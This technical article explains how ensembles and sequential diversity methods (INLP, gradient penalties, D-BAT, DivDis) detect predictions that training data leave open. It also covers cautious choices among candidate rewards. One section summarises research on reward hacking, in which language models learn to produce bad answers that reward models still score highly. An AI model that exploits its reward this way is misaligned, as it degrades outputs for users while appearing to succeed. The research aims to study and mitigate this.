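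### Copies of one feature and choices within many groups

For ANDs, the number of members needed depends much more on how the features are grouped than on how many hypotheses fit. Suppose we divide 20 features into g groups of s features each and give the learner the same kind of data as before, with one positive example in which every feature is 1 and, for each group, one negative example in which that whole group is 0. A consistent AND uses at least one feature from every group, so (2^s − 1)^g ANDs fit. By the same argument as for pairs, flagging every open label takes s^g members when s is at least 2.

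| Groups | Features in each | Consistent ANDs | Members needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,046,529 | 100 |
| 4 | 5 | 923,521 | 625 |
| 5 | 4 | 759,375 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 2 | 59,049 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row covers 20 redundant features that are identical in the training data. This case has almost 18 times as many consistent ANDs as the ten pairs but needs only 20 members, because each extra copy adds just one member. When there are several groups of copies, the learner has to choose within each group independently, so the numbers of choices multiply.

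The cows and camels example is close to the first row, because the animal, the ground and the sky all indicate the same answer. A rule with several separate requirements is closer to the lower rows. For example, a bank might approve a loan only if the applicant has a steady income, a confirmed identity and a good repayment record. If the data contain five interchangeable indicators of each requirement, an ensemble of ANDs needs 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 members to flag every open case.

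The number of labels needed from a person depends much less on the grouping. One well-chosen label per feature identifies an AND, so 20 labels are enough in every row of the table, including the two rows where an ensemble would need 1,024 members just to show which labels are open.

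## Extreme hypotheses for linear predictors and cautious decisions

With 20 features in ten pairs, an ensemble of ANDs needs 1,024 members to flag every open label. When predictions are numbers that depend linearly on the features, far fewer members are enough, even though infinitely many hypotheses may fit the data. A *linear predictor* gives each of d features a weight and predicts w·x, the sum of each feature times its weight. Unlike a weighted vote, it doesn't compare this sum to a threshold.

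In the example with the animal, the ground and the sky, the prediction is now a score for "cow". In training, either all three features are 1 and the score is 1, or all three are 0 and the score is 0. The weights fit these data exactly when w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1, which defines a plane with two free dimensions. A cow on grass under a clear sky (110) gets the score w₁ + w₂, which can be any number. But a hazy photograph with all three features at ½ gets a score of ½ from every consistent choice of weights, although the training data contain nothing like it.

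The same reasoning works for any number of features:

1. Start from one consistent set of weights w₀. Adding v to it keeps the fit exactly when v·x = 0 for every training input x. If r of the training inputs are independent, such v form a flat space with m = d − r dimensions.
2. If a new input is a combination of training inputs (in their *span*), then v·x = 0 for it too, so all consistent weights predict the same value.
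3. Otherwise the new input has a leftover part u, perpendicular to every training input. We may add any multiple of u to w₀ without spoiling the fit, and this moves the prediction as far as we like in either direction.
4. Choose m independent directions v₁, …, v_m in the free space and take the members w₀, w₀ + v₁, …, w₀ + v_m. If they all agree on an input, it is perpendicular to the whole free space, so u is zero and the input lies in the span.

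So m + 1 members detect every open prediction. With only m members, the differences between them span at most m − 1 dimensions, so they miss at least one free direction, and all the members agree on an input that points along it. For k redundant features, m is k − 1, and the k predictors that each use a single feature form a suitable ensemble.

### Abstaining in linear regression

A learner in the "knows what it knows" framework can use the same fact. Suppose it predicts only when an input lies in the span of the inputs it has seen. Each time it abstains, it receives the label of an input outside that span, which adds a dimension to the span. Without noise, it therefore abstains at most d times. After training on ten redundant features, it can abstain at most nine more times, compared with 1,022 when the right rule could be any AND of those features.

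When labels are noisy, the data determine a prediction only to a degree. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) describes an algorithm that adds one invented observation for each weight, with an arbitrary target. If the invented observations could change the prediction much, the algorithm outputs "don't know". Suppose all n real inputs are identical, with a single feature set to 1. The estimated weight for that feature is then the average of n real targets and one invented target, so the invented target counts for 1/(n + 1) of the estimate. Its influence is 1% after 99 real observations, and 100% for a feature with no real observations.

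How cautious such a learner should be depends on the penalty for errors. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats the framework as the case in which the penalty is infinite for a wrong answer and finite for an abstention.

### Detecting disagreement and measuring it

Two consistent members drawn at random would almost certainly disagree at least slightly on any given open input. But trained networks disagree slightly on every input, so in practice the size of the disagreement matters, and a small ensemble can badly misestimate it.

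Suppose the free part v can be any vector of length at most R. For an input whose leftover part has length 1, predictions can then differ from w₀·x by up to R in either direction. Suppose also that an ensemble has m members, each at distance R from w₀, in m perpendicular directions. If the leftover part makes equal angles with all of these directions, each member's prediction differs from w₀·x by only R/√m. With m = 100, this is a tenth of the largest possible difference. Adding the m opposite members gives differences in both directions, but no larger ones.

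Adding members corrects this slowly. A member at distance R reaches at least half of the largest possible upward departure only if it lies within 60° of the leftover part, and at most a fraction e^(−m/8) of directions are that close. An ensemble therefore needs at least e^(m/8) members to reach half of the departure for every input, or about 268,000 when m = 100. The largest departure equals R times the length of the leftover part, so it can be calculated directly without an ensemble.

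If each free weight can instead vary independently between −1 and 1, the free weights fill a cube with 2^m corners. The largest prediction occurs at one of these corners, and each corner gives the largest prediction for some input. To find the corner for a given input, we only need to set each free weight to 1 where the leftover part has a positive coordinate and to −1 where it has a negative one. For coordinates (2, −1, 3), the corner is (1, −1, 1), which adds 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 to the prediction, while the opposite corner subtracts 6.

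| Consistent weights | Members that give the exact range for every input | Direct calculation for one input |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant features, no negative weights | m + 1 | Smallest and largest feature |
| Cube | 2^m | m signs |
| Ball | Infinitely many | One length |

In the first row, the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so every prediction is a weighted average of the features. The extreme hypotheses are the single features, which both detect the range and measure it exactly. For a neural network, nobody knows the shape of the set of consistent weights, so we can't use the direct calculations or a correction by √m.

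### Small ensembles that explore

An ensemble that keeps collecting data can work with less than a full measurement. In a *linear bandit*, a learner repeatedly chooses an action x and receives the reward w·x plus noise, without knowing w. Its *regret* is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best action. *Ensemble sampling* trains several members, each on rewards with different random noise added. In each round, it picks a member at random and takes the action for which that member predicts the highest reward.

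Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023), in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits*, proved that an ensemble whose size is of order d log T keeps regret over T rounds to order (d log T)^(5/2) × √T, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. The best earlier valid bound required an ensemble that grew in proportion to T and, for actions that fill a ball, exponentially with d.

This result describes how ensemble size grows and is not a recommendation for what size to use. With d = 10, 10,000 rounds and a 5% chance of failure, the constants in the theorem of Janz and colleagues give about 40,000 members, more than one per round. For a million rounds, the figure rises only to about 51,000.

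Later work has improved both parts of the bound. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) reduced the regret to about d^(3/2) × √T, ignoring logarithms, with an ensemble of the same order. The proof requires that, at all times and for every direction, at least a tenth of the members lean far enough in that direction. The algorithm enlarges the random differences between members to match the size of the set of plausible weights, which makes up for the kind of understatement that a ball produces.

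In *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, Hwang and Oh (2026) draw fresh perturbations whenever the collected data have changed substantially, which lowers the required ensemble size to the order of d log d + d log log T. For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, ignoring constants, this is about 49, compared with 138 for d log T.

The number of members can't fall much below d, however. Janz and colleagues proved in their 2026 paper that with d/2 members or fewer, some problems produce a regret of at least a quarter of the number of rounds, with probability at least one half. Suppose the possible actions fill a ball:

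1. The best action according to a member points in the same direction as that member's weights.
2. The first action therefore lies in the span of the members' initial weights, and so does anything the members learn from it.
3. The same holds in every later round, so the learner never tries a direction that was missing at the start.
4. If at least half of the squared length of the true weights lies outside this span, even the best action inside it loses at least 1 − √½, or 29%, of the possible reward in every round.

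This is the same failure that occurs when an ensemble has too few members to detect open predictions. No ensemble member disagrees about the missing direction, so the learner has no reason to test it.

### Choosing a policy when the reward is uncertain

Suppose an agent has several candidate rewards that all fit its training data, and each is linear in d features of what the agent brings about, such as coins collected or distance covered. A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, produces an average amount f of each feature, and a reward with weights w values the policy at w·f. A cautious agent can choose the policy whose lowest value under any candidate is as high as possible. If each of ten weights can be either low or high, there are 1,024 candidates, but at most d + 1 = 11 of them determine how much the agent can guarantee:

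1. Let V be the highest value that any policy can guarantee against all the candidates. Policies may choose between others at random.
2. By the minimax theorem of game theory, there is a weighted average of the candidates under which no policy is worth more than V.
3. This average is a point in d dimensions. Carathéodory's theorem states that any weighted average of points in d dimensions is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them.
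4. Keep only those d + 1 candidates. If a policy guaranteed more than V against them, it would also be worth more than V under their average, which step 2 rules out. The original cautious policy still guarantees V, so the best guarantee is unchanged.

The theorem does not reveal which 11 rewards matter, and they depend on the whole problem. An agent can find a sufficient list with a loop:

1. Start a list with any one candidate reward.
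2. Find the policy with the best worst case over the list.
3. Find the candidate, on the list or off it, under which this policy does worst. With low and high weights, take the low weight for each feature that the policy increases and the high weight for each that it decreases.
4. If this candidate gives the policy less than every reward on the list does, add it and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

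When the loop stops, the policy guarantees as much against all the candidates as it does against the list. No policy can guarantee more against all the candidates than the best policy guarantees against the list, so this is the best cautious policy. The list may grow beyond d + 1 rewards because some early additions turn out to be unnecessary. The check in step 3 is useful even if the right 11 rewards are known from the start, since several policies may tie against those 11 and only some of them do equally well against the rest.

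### Two rewards by hand

Armstrong gives the example of a system trained on videos of happy people. Its training data fit both "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people". Let R₁ count happy people and R₂ count videos. Suppose the system has 100 hours, and each hour makes either one person happy or three videos. If it spends a hours on people and the rest on videos, then R₁ = a and R₂ = 300 − 3a.

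If the loop starts with R₂ alone, the best policy spends no time on people and makes 300 videos. Of the candidate rewards, R₁ gives this policy the lowest value, 0, so the loop adds R₁ to the list. The lower of the two rewards is now highest when a = 300 − 3a, which gives a = 75. Both rewards are then 75 and the loop stops. The average in the proof is ¾R₁ + ¼R₂, which equals 75 for every a. An agent given only this average would have no reason to prefer 75 hours to any other number, so it has to keep the two rewards separate.

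Armstrong suggests a different conservative way to combine the rewards, log R₁ + log R₂. The logarithm falls without limit as a reward approaches zero, so the agent never abandons either goal.

| What the agent maximises | Hours on people | Happy people | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ + R₂ | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| The lower of R₁ and R₂ | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| log R₁ + log R₂ | 50 | 50 | 150 |

The two cautious rules have opposite weaknesses. Suppose each video lasts two minutes and we measure videos in minutes instead of counting them. This doubles R₂, and the worst-case rule now assigns 86 hours to people, although only the unit has changed. The logarithmic mix still assigns 50 hours, because doubling a reward only adds a constant to its logarithm.

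The logarithmic mix is sensitive to near-copies of a reward. With one reward about people and 99 slightly different rewards about videos, it allocates about one hour to people and 99 to videos. Near-copies hardly affect the worst-case rule. Armstrong expects many more than two rewards in practice, but thinks the simplest ones will fall into two rough groups, those about the video feed and those about the people in the world. If so, someone who uses the logarithmic mix should choose one reward from each group, or else the group with more variants will dominate.

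### Limits of worst-case caution

A stored list of rewards can become out of date when the agent gains new options. Suppose two features each have a weight of 1 or 3, and at first every policy increases both. The worst candidate is then always (1, 1), so the list needs only that one. Then the agent discovers a policy that adds 5 to the first feature and takes 2 from the second. An agent that kept only the old list would choose this policy over one that adds 1 to each feature, because under (1, 1) the new policy is worth 3 and the other is worth 2. But under (1, 3) the new policy is worth 5 − 6 = −1.

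The guarantee also covers only the candidates and their weighted averages, a set called the *convex hull*. In the happy people example, the cautious policy is worth 75 under any weighted average of R₁ and R₂. But if videos do harm and the true reward is R₁ − R₂, the policy is worth 75 − 75 = 0, while spending all 100 hours on people would be worth 100.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for robots that maintains the set of rewards that are consistent with a person's comparisons of pairs of movements. The person compares only pairs on which rewards in the set disagree. As with a wrong label in candidate elimination, one false answer could permanently remove the true reward, so the method allows for up to a fixed share of false answers in each batch and removes fewer rewards.

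Admitting more candidates can make the agent too cautious. If one candidate is a reward that deducts one point for every hour of activity of any kind, the best guarantee is zero, which the system achieves by doing nothing. In the linear case, if nothing limits the free weights, any policy that produces outcomes outside the span of the training data has a worst case of minus infinity, so the agent can consider only policies whose value the data fully determine. If the free weights fill a ball of radius R, the worst case is w₀·f minus R times the length of the part of f outside that span. The agent may then depart from familiar outcomes when the expected gain is large enough. But the data do not determine R, so someone has to choose how much caution is reasonable.

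### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models face this problem when they train on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As these answers become less like the ones people compared, the language model may produce bad answers that still score well, which researchers call *reward hacking* or overoptimisation.

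In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models from different seeds. They compared combining the scores by the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Taking the minimum applies the worst-case rule, with the ensemble members as the candidates. A larger reward model stood in for the human judge, and in some tests they flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between people.

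When a language model produced up to 12,500 answers and the ensemble picked the best, quality was about 30% higher than with a single reward model. With flipped labels, the gain was about 75%. The minimum and the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation in this test, but the mean did not when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but removed it only when combined with a small penalty for departing from the original language model. With a single reward model, removing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped, but a fifth made little difference in most cases.

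It would be a mistake to conclude that four members represent the plausible rewards. Additional seeds may simply repeat the same errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined this by pretraining five language models from scratch with different seeds and making five reward models from each. On summaries, they measured how often the chosen answer beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model:

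| Reward used to choose the answer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90% |

These figures use the mean score. Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum inferior overall to the other rules.

Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. No way of combining the scores can correct an error that every member makes, because the true reward then lies outside the convex hull. Training also pushes the language model toward these cases, since they are where high scores are easiest to get.

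Recent theory has clarified how the three rules are related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one formula for a cautious reward,

−β × ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r runs over the members' scores and a smaller β means more caution. When β is very large this gives the mean, and as β approaches zero it gives the minimum. The variance penalty, mean − variance/(2β), is exact if the scores follow a bell curve and an approximation otherwise. Suppose eight of ten members give an answer a score of 1 and two give it 0:

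| β | Cautious reward | With the variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

In the last row, the variance penalty puts the answer's score below the score that any member gave it, and no weighted average of the members' scores could be that low. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate a relative error of about 71% with five members. Their paper contains no experiments, so it does not show which rule works best in practice.

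Other work has looked for ways to vary ensemble members with fewer resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensemble members that each had their own small adjustments to the network's internal weights resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in their final layer.

Caution at another stage of training may even be harmful, though the evidence is weak. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained three language models with increasingly strong penalties for departing from a reference model, then optimised each against three reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose with the penalty, from 31 to 43 to 146. But three results would appear in this order by chance one time in six, and for most of the training the gap between proxy and true reward had the opposite sign to one that would indicate hacking.

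One can also estimate directly how unfamiliar an answer is, without comparing ensemble members. For a linear predictor, the length of the leftover part gives such an estimate. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error suggests an unusual answer, so they subtracted a multiple of the error from the answer's score.

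On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing the best of 512 answers by the reward model alone gave 71.5% accuracy, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer answers. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.1%. The method can still fail when the reward model is poor enough. On hard general reasoning problems, for which Yu and colleagues did not retrain the small network, accuracy was 1.7% with the reward model alone and 11.0% with the reward model and penalty combined. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer gave 22.1%.

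## Searching for one new feature after another

When training favours some features over others, an ensemble may need hundreds of members to collect ten features, because most members repeat what earlier ones have learned. A sequential search tries to prevent this repetition. It trains one model as usual, then a second that must fit the same labels without using what the first one used, then a third that must avoid what either of them used, and so on. If every step works, the search finds ten redundant features with ten members.

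The search needs a test for whether two models use the same thing. Most published methods require the models to be *orthogonal*, meaning that some inner product between them is zero, but they apply this to different objects:

- *Orthogonal weights*: two linear models with scores w·x and v·x have w·v = 0.
- *Orthogonal input gradients*: a model's input gradient lists how much its output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. At every training input, the gradients of the two models have an inner product of zero.
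- *Orthogonal predictions*: if we write the labels as +1 and −1, the product of the two models' predictions averages zero over some collection of inputs. The models then agree on exactly half of the collection.

The input gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so the conditions on weights and gradients are the same for these models. The condition on predictions depends on the collection of inputs. Xu and Zheng (2023), in *Neural Feature Learning in Function Space*, define the inner product of two functions as the average of their product under a chosen reference distribution. The collection has to include mixed inputs, because consistent hypotheses give the same label to every training input and so can't be orthogonal on the training data alone.

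### Removing one direction at a time

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection, which enforces orthogonal weights. It starts from a list of vectors, each with a label, and works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights w, using an ordinary classification loss.
2. Replace every vector x by x − (w·x/|w|²)w, which removes the part of x that points along w.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and repeat until classifiers do no better than chance.

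A classifier that comes after step 2 can only use directions orthogonal to w. With two labels, each round removes one dimension, so vectors of d numbers allow at most d rounds.

*Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)* was originally meant to erase information, such as gender, from word vectors. Projecting out one direction is seldom enough. The paper explains that word vectors still cluster by gender after the direction from "she" to "he" is removed, because gender is correlated with several orthogonal directions. We can treat the classifiers that INLP discards along the way as the members of an ensemble.

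Suppose there are three redundant features with values 1 and −1, so the training inputs are (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). If the first classifier uses only x₁, the projection turns these inputs into (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, −1), and the search can go on to find x₂ and x₃. But gradient descent from zero weights puts equal weight on all three features. Removing that direction moves both inputs to (0, 0, 0), and the search ends after one member, which is the majority vote of the three features. So orthogonality alone doesn't make the search find features one at a time. Something else in the training also has to make the members sparse.

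Orthogonal weights are also weak evidence that two classifiers carry different information. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) describes an exception. If the inputs of each class follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, then scores along orthogonal directions are independent once the label is known. But in a network's internal representations, the spread usually differs greatly between directions.

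### Truth-like directions in a language model

A search of this kind on a language model produced a striking number of members. *Contrast-consistent search* looks for a direction in a model's internal activations that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels. For each yes-no question, a linear probe reads the activations for the question followed by "Yes" and for the question followed by "No", and gives probabilities p₀ and p₁ that these are true. Training minimises the average of

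min(p₀, p₁)² + (p₀ + p₁ − 1)²,

which is zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, ran the search from ten random seeds and got roughly the same direction each time. Roger then forced each new probe to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion weights, removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%, and average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 probes. (Some of this accuracy comes cheaply. On some easy data sets, untrained random probes averaged 75%, after a flip of all the answers if a probe was below 50%.)

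It might seem that the model stores the same information at least 20 times. But when Roger removed a different direction, the difference between the average activations for true and for false statements, accuracy fell to about 50% at once. Simple geometry explains how both results can hold. Let δ be the difference between the two class means:

1. Along a direction u of length 1, the class means are u·δ apart.
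2. For orthogonal directions, the squares of these gaps add up to at most |δ|², by Pythagoras's theorem.
3. So at most |δ|²/c² orthogonal directions can have a gap of c or more.
4. Any direction orthogonal to δ has a gap of zero.

Ten redundant features with values 1 and −1 have |δ|² = 10 × 2² = 40. At most ten orthogonal directions can have a gap of 2, the gap of a single feature, and at most two can have a gap of 4. If Roger's 20 directions had equal gaps, each would account for at most a twentieth of |δ|². Removing one would leave at least 95% of it, while removing δ closes every gap. A classifier can still beat chance when the means are equal, because a few extreme values can shift a mean, but in these data equal means nearly prevented it.

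The 20 probes may not count as 20 hypotheses. In the comments on Roger's post, one of the creators of contrast-consistent search argued that they might all sort statements the same way, because many different planes can separate two distant clusters. Roger pointed out that combinations of the probes are often good candidates too, so picking the right one takes at least 20 bits, one for whether to include each probe. Both can be right. The 20 directions give 2^20, or about a million, such combinations of weights, but under the convention of merging functions that agree on the unlabelled data, these count as one hypothesis if they give the same answers on every statement of interest. Settling the question would require statements on which the probes disagree, and comparing the probes' mistakes would also help. If 19 probes with 91% accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority would be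 wrong only once or twice in a million questions. Roger expected little gain from combining them, which would mean that their mistakes largely coincide.

### From weights to input gradients

Comparing the weights of two deep networks doesn't show whether they compute different functions. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that rearranging or rescaling a network's weights can leave its function unchanged. Input gradients avoid this problem because they depend only on the function.

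*Shielded Representations* (2023) uses gradients to extend null-space projection to networks. Let f(x) be a classifier's log-odds for the label, which is zero where the classifier is undecided. The method moves each vector to

x − f(x) ∇f(x)/|∇f(x)|².

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w, so this is the projection in step 2. For a network, each vector moves in its own direction, so the set of vectors does not lose a dimension.

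Teney and colleagues instead train all the members in parallel and penalise similar gradients. With members g₁, g₂ and so on, they minimise

the sum of the members' classification losses + λ × the sum of ∇gᵢ(x)·∇gⱼ(x) over all pairs of members and all training inputs x,

where each gradient is that of the member's highest class score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that near a training input x₀, a member's output is about g(x₀) + (x − x₀)·∇g(x₀). Fitting the labels makes the first term the same for every member. If the gradients differ, the outputs move apart as x moves away from x₀. The networks can share a feature extractor, in which case the gradients are with respect to its output.

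The penalty is not smallest when the gradients are orthogonal, because an inner product is negative when they point in opposite directions. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) replaces it with the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is smallest when they are orthogonal. The paper also relates the squared cosine to mutual information, which measures how much one member's output reveals about the other's. If we add very small random noise to an input, the mutual information between the two outputs is −½ ln(1 − cos²). This is zero for orthogonal gradients and only 0.005 for a cosine of 0.1.

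### What orthogonal gradients leave open

Orthogonal gradients do not ensure that each member relies on one feature. Take three redundant features with values 0 and 1 again, and these three linear members:

- a = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ − ⅓x₃
- b = ⅔x₁ − ⅓x₂ + ⅔x₃
- c = −⅓x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅔x₃

All three output 0 for 000 and 1 for 111, so they fit the data. The inner product of any two sets of weights is 4/9 − 2/9 − 2/9 = 0, so they meet the condition as well as x₁, x₂ and x₃ do. But each uses all the features and gives one of them a negative weight. Let the features be the animal, the ground and the sky, and let a score above ½ mean "cow". Member a gives a cow on sand under a clear sky a score of ⅔, so it outputs "cow". If the sky is cloudy, which is further evidence for a cow, the score falls to ⅓ and member a outputs "camel".

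Members can also have orthogonal gradients and still make the same prediction for every real input. Suppose one pixel p is always 0 in photographs. The models x₁ + p and x₁ − p have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal, yet both output x₁ for every photograph. Teney and colleagues address this in their 2022 paper with an *on-manifold* penalty. They use unlabelled images to learn the directions in which natural images vary, then penalise each member by the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient that lies along those directions. In the example, photographs vary only along x₁, so each gradient has a part of length 1 outside that direction and each model gets a penalty of 1. They settled for a penalty because training failed in early experiments that forced the gradients to lie exactly along the learned directions.

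They give a further reason for it, which is that the number of models that satisfy the independence condition grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. This is true only if small overlaps are allowed. At one training input with d dimensions, at most d gradients can be exactly orthogonal, unless some are zero. But near-orthogonality is much easier:

1. Choose N lists of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, two lists have a cosine above ε in size with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/2).
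2. There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs is below N²e^(−dε²/2).
3. If N is at most e^(dε²/4), this is at most 1, so some choice of lists has no bad pair.

For an image of 10,000 numbers and ε = 0.1, N can be e^25, or about 72 billion, whereas exact orthogonality limits it to 10,000. A penalty that allows a squared cosine of 0.01 therefore barely limits the number of members.

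The 2021 paper states that the method does not guarantee finding a robust predictor. It did find all four predictive parts of some artificial four-part images, but it helped little when Pagliardini and colleagues used it with a two-member ensemble on a similar task. They suspect that networks have many ways to make gradients orthogonal while using the same information.

### Dividing out what a classifier knows

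If the redundant features predict the label imperfectly, we can directly compute predictions that ignore one of them. Xu and colleagues call two properties of an input orthogonal if they are independent given the label and together determine the input. They train a classifier on all the features and divide its odds by the odds of the classifier they want to avoid.

Suppose there are equally many photographs of cows and camels. The ground indicates the correct animal in 80% of them, and the animal's appearance, as a classifier sees it, does so in 90%, independently of the ground. When both indicate a cow, the full classifier gives odds of 4 × 9 = 36 to 1 in favor of a cow. Dividing by the ground classifier's odds of 4 to 1 leaves 9 to 1, the odds from the animal's appearance alone.

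When the correlation is complete, both sets of odds are infinite and dividing them is meaningless. Xu and colleagues therefore require that every possible input can occur with every label. They also note that simplicity bias may keep the full classifier from using all the features, and if it does, nothing is left after the division. When the features are strictly redundant, the labelled data cannot provide the missing comparison, so the methods that compare predictions use unlabelled data.

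### Training the next model to disagree

Pagliardini and colleagues call their method D-BAT, short for "diversity by disagreement training". It trains the first model normally. Let p₁ and p₀ be the probabilities that this model gives to the labels 1 and 0 for an unlabelled input, and q₁ and q₀ those of the second model. The second model then minimises

its loss on the labelled data + α × the average of −ln(p₀q₁ + p₁q₀) over the unlabelled data.

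The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models give different labels if each draws its label at random according to its predicted probabilities. If the models favor opposite labels with 90% confidence each, the penalty is −ln 0.82 = 0.20. If they favor the same label with that confidence, it is −ln 0.18 = 1.71. For a third or later model, the penalty is an average over all earlier models. Pagliardini and colleagues tried training two models at once, but this was less stable and tended to produce two fairly complicated models, neither of which was the simplest.

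The penalty comes from a worst-case argument. If the right rule fits the training data, the first model's error on the unlabelled inputs is at most the largest disagreement between that model and any hypothesis that fits the training data. If a second model reaches this maximum, its disagreement with the first is therefore an upper limit on the first model's error.

For two redundant features, D-BAT's Theorem 3.1 promises more, namely that the second model is the other feature. Suppose the first model outputs x₁ with certainty, and the unlabelled data consist of 10 and 01 in equal numbers:

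1. On 10, the first model outputs 1, so p₁ = 1 and the penalty is −ln q₀.
2. On 01, it outputs 0, so the penalty is −ln q₁.
3. Both penalties reach their minimum of zero when the second model gives 0 for 10 and 1 for 01, each with certainty.
4. Fitting the training data requires 0 for 00 and 1 for 11.
5. The only function with these four outputs is x₂.

The proof depends on the unlabelled data containing mixed inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that even then, a large network may find an easier way to disagree. For example, if the unlabelled photographs come from a different camera, the second model can learn to recognise that camera's pictures and reverse the first model's answers only on those.

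### Why the proof stops at two features

With three features, the same steps give a different result. The first model again outputs x₁, and the unlabelled data are the six mixed inputs. The second model has to output the opposite of x₁ on each of them:

| Rule | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (first model) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
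| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second model reverses x₁ on every mixed input and still fits the training data, so we can call it the *contrary* of x₁. It differs from both x₂ and x₃, matching each on only four of the six mixed inputs. It is the same rule as member c above, with a threshold of ½, so the last layer of an ordinary network can express it. With ten features, the contrary of x₁ matches x₂ on 512 of the 1,022 mixed inputs, which is hardly better than chance.

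The first two models give opposite labels to every mixed input. There are only two labels, so any definite answer from a third model agrees with one of them. If the third model gives label 1 a probability q, its average penalty is −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = ½. The best third model therefore fits the training data and gives each label a probability of 50% on every mixed input. The same holds for the fourth and all later models, so D-BAT's objective yields no new hypotheses after the second.

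Real training may do better than this, because it doesn't minimise the objective exactly. At 90% confidence, the average penalty is 0.70 for x₂ and 0.20 for the contrary rule. Pagliardini and colleagues used values of α from 1 down to 0.000001, and with a small α, simplicity bias could easily outweigh this difference of 0.5. Training would then find the feature because of that bias, and the theorem would not apply. The exact solution is still useful because x₁ and its contrary disagree on every mixed input, so comparing them detects every open label.

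### Independence instead of disagreement

Lee and colleagues chose a different condition for their method, DivDis, because a model and its exact opposite disagree everywhere while using the same features. They train several heads of one network jointly and minimise

the heads' losses on the labelled data + λ₁ × the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on the unlabelled data + λ₂ × a term that keeps each head's overall share of each label close to an expected share.

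The last term stops a head from giving all the unlabelled data the same label. Mutual information is zero when two heads' predictions are independent. If all eight patterns of three features are equally common, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are pairwise independent, so three heads can use one feature each with zero mutual information between them. The contrary of x₁ matches x₁ on only two of the eight patterns, so requiring independence rules out pairing the two.

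Requiring independent predictions also limits how many heads can differ fully. Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads on points in a square, with labelled points only in two opposite quarters, and the heads' boundaries spread over the whole range of straight lines that fit. If the unlabelled points fill the square evenly and the lines pass through its centre, two lines give independent predictions only when they are at right angles. The lines that fit span exactly 90°, so only the two heads at the ends of the range can be independent of each other, and the predictions of the other 18 depend to some degree on those of every other head.

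### How the unlabelled data changes the second model

Benoit and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that the two conditions suit different unlabelled data. To compare only the losses, they made DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that trains one model after another. Their task also uses points in a square. The correct rule is "the point is in the right half", but all the training points are in the upper left and lower right quarters, so "the point is in the lower half" fits too. Each model divides the square with a straight line through the centre. The first model learns the lower-half rule, and the second starts from the first one's line and rotates it.

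As the line turns, the two models disagree on the points it has swept over. D-BAT aims to sweep over all the unlabelled points, and DivDis-Seq over half of them:

| Unlabelled points | D-BAT's second model | DivDis-Seq's second model |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the two quarters without training points | Turns 90°: the right rule | Turns 45°: a diagonal |
| Evenly over all four quarters | Turns 180°: the opposite of the first model | Turns 90°: the right rule |

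In tests with 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, trained classifiers behaved as the proposition predicts. Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern on two-part images.

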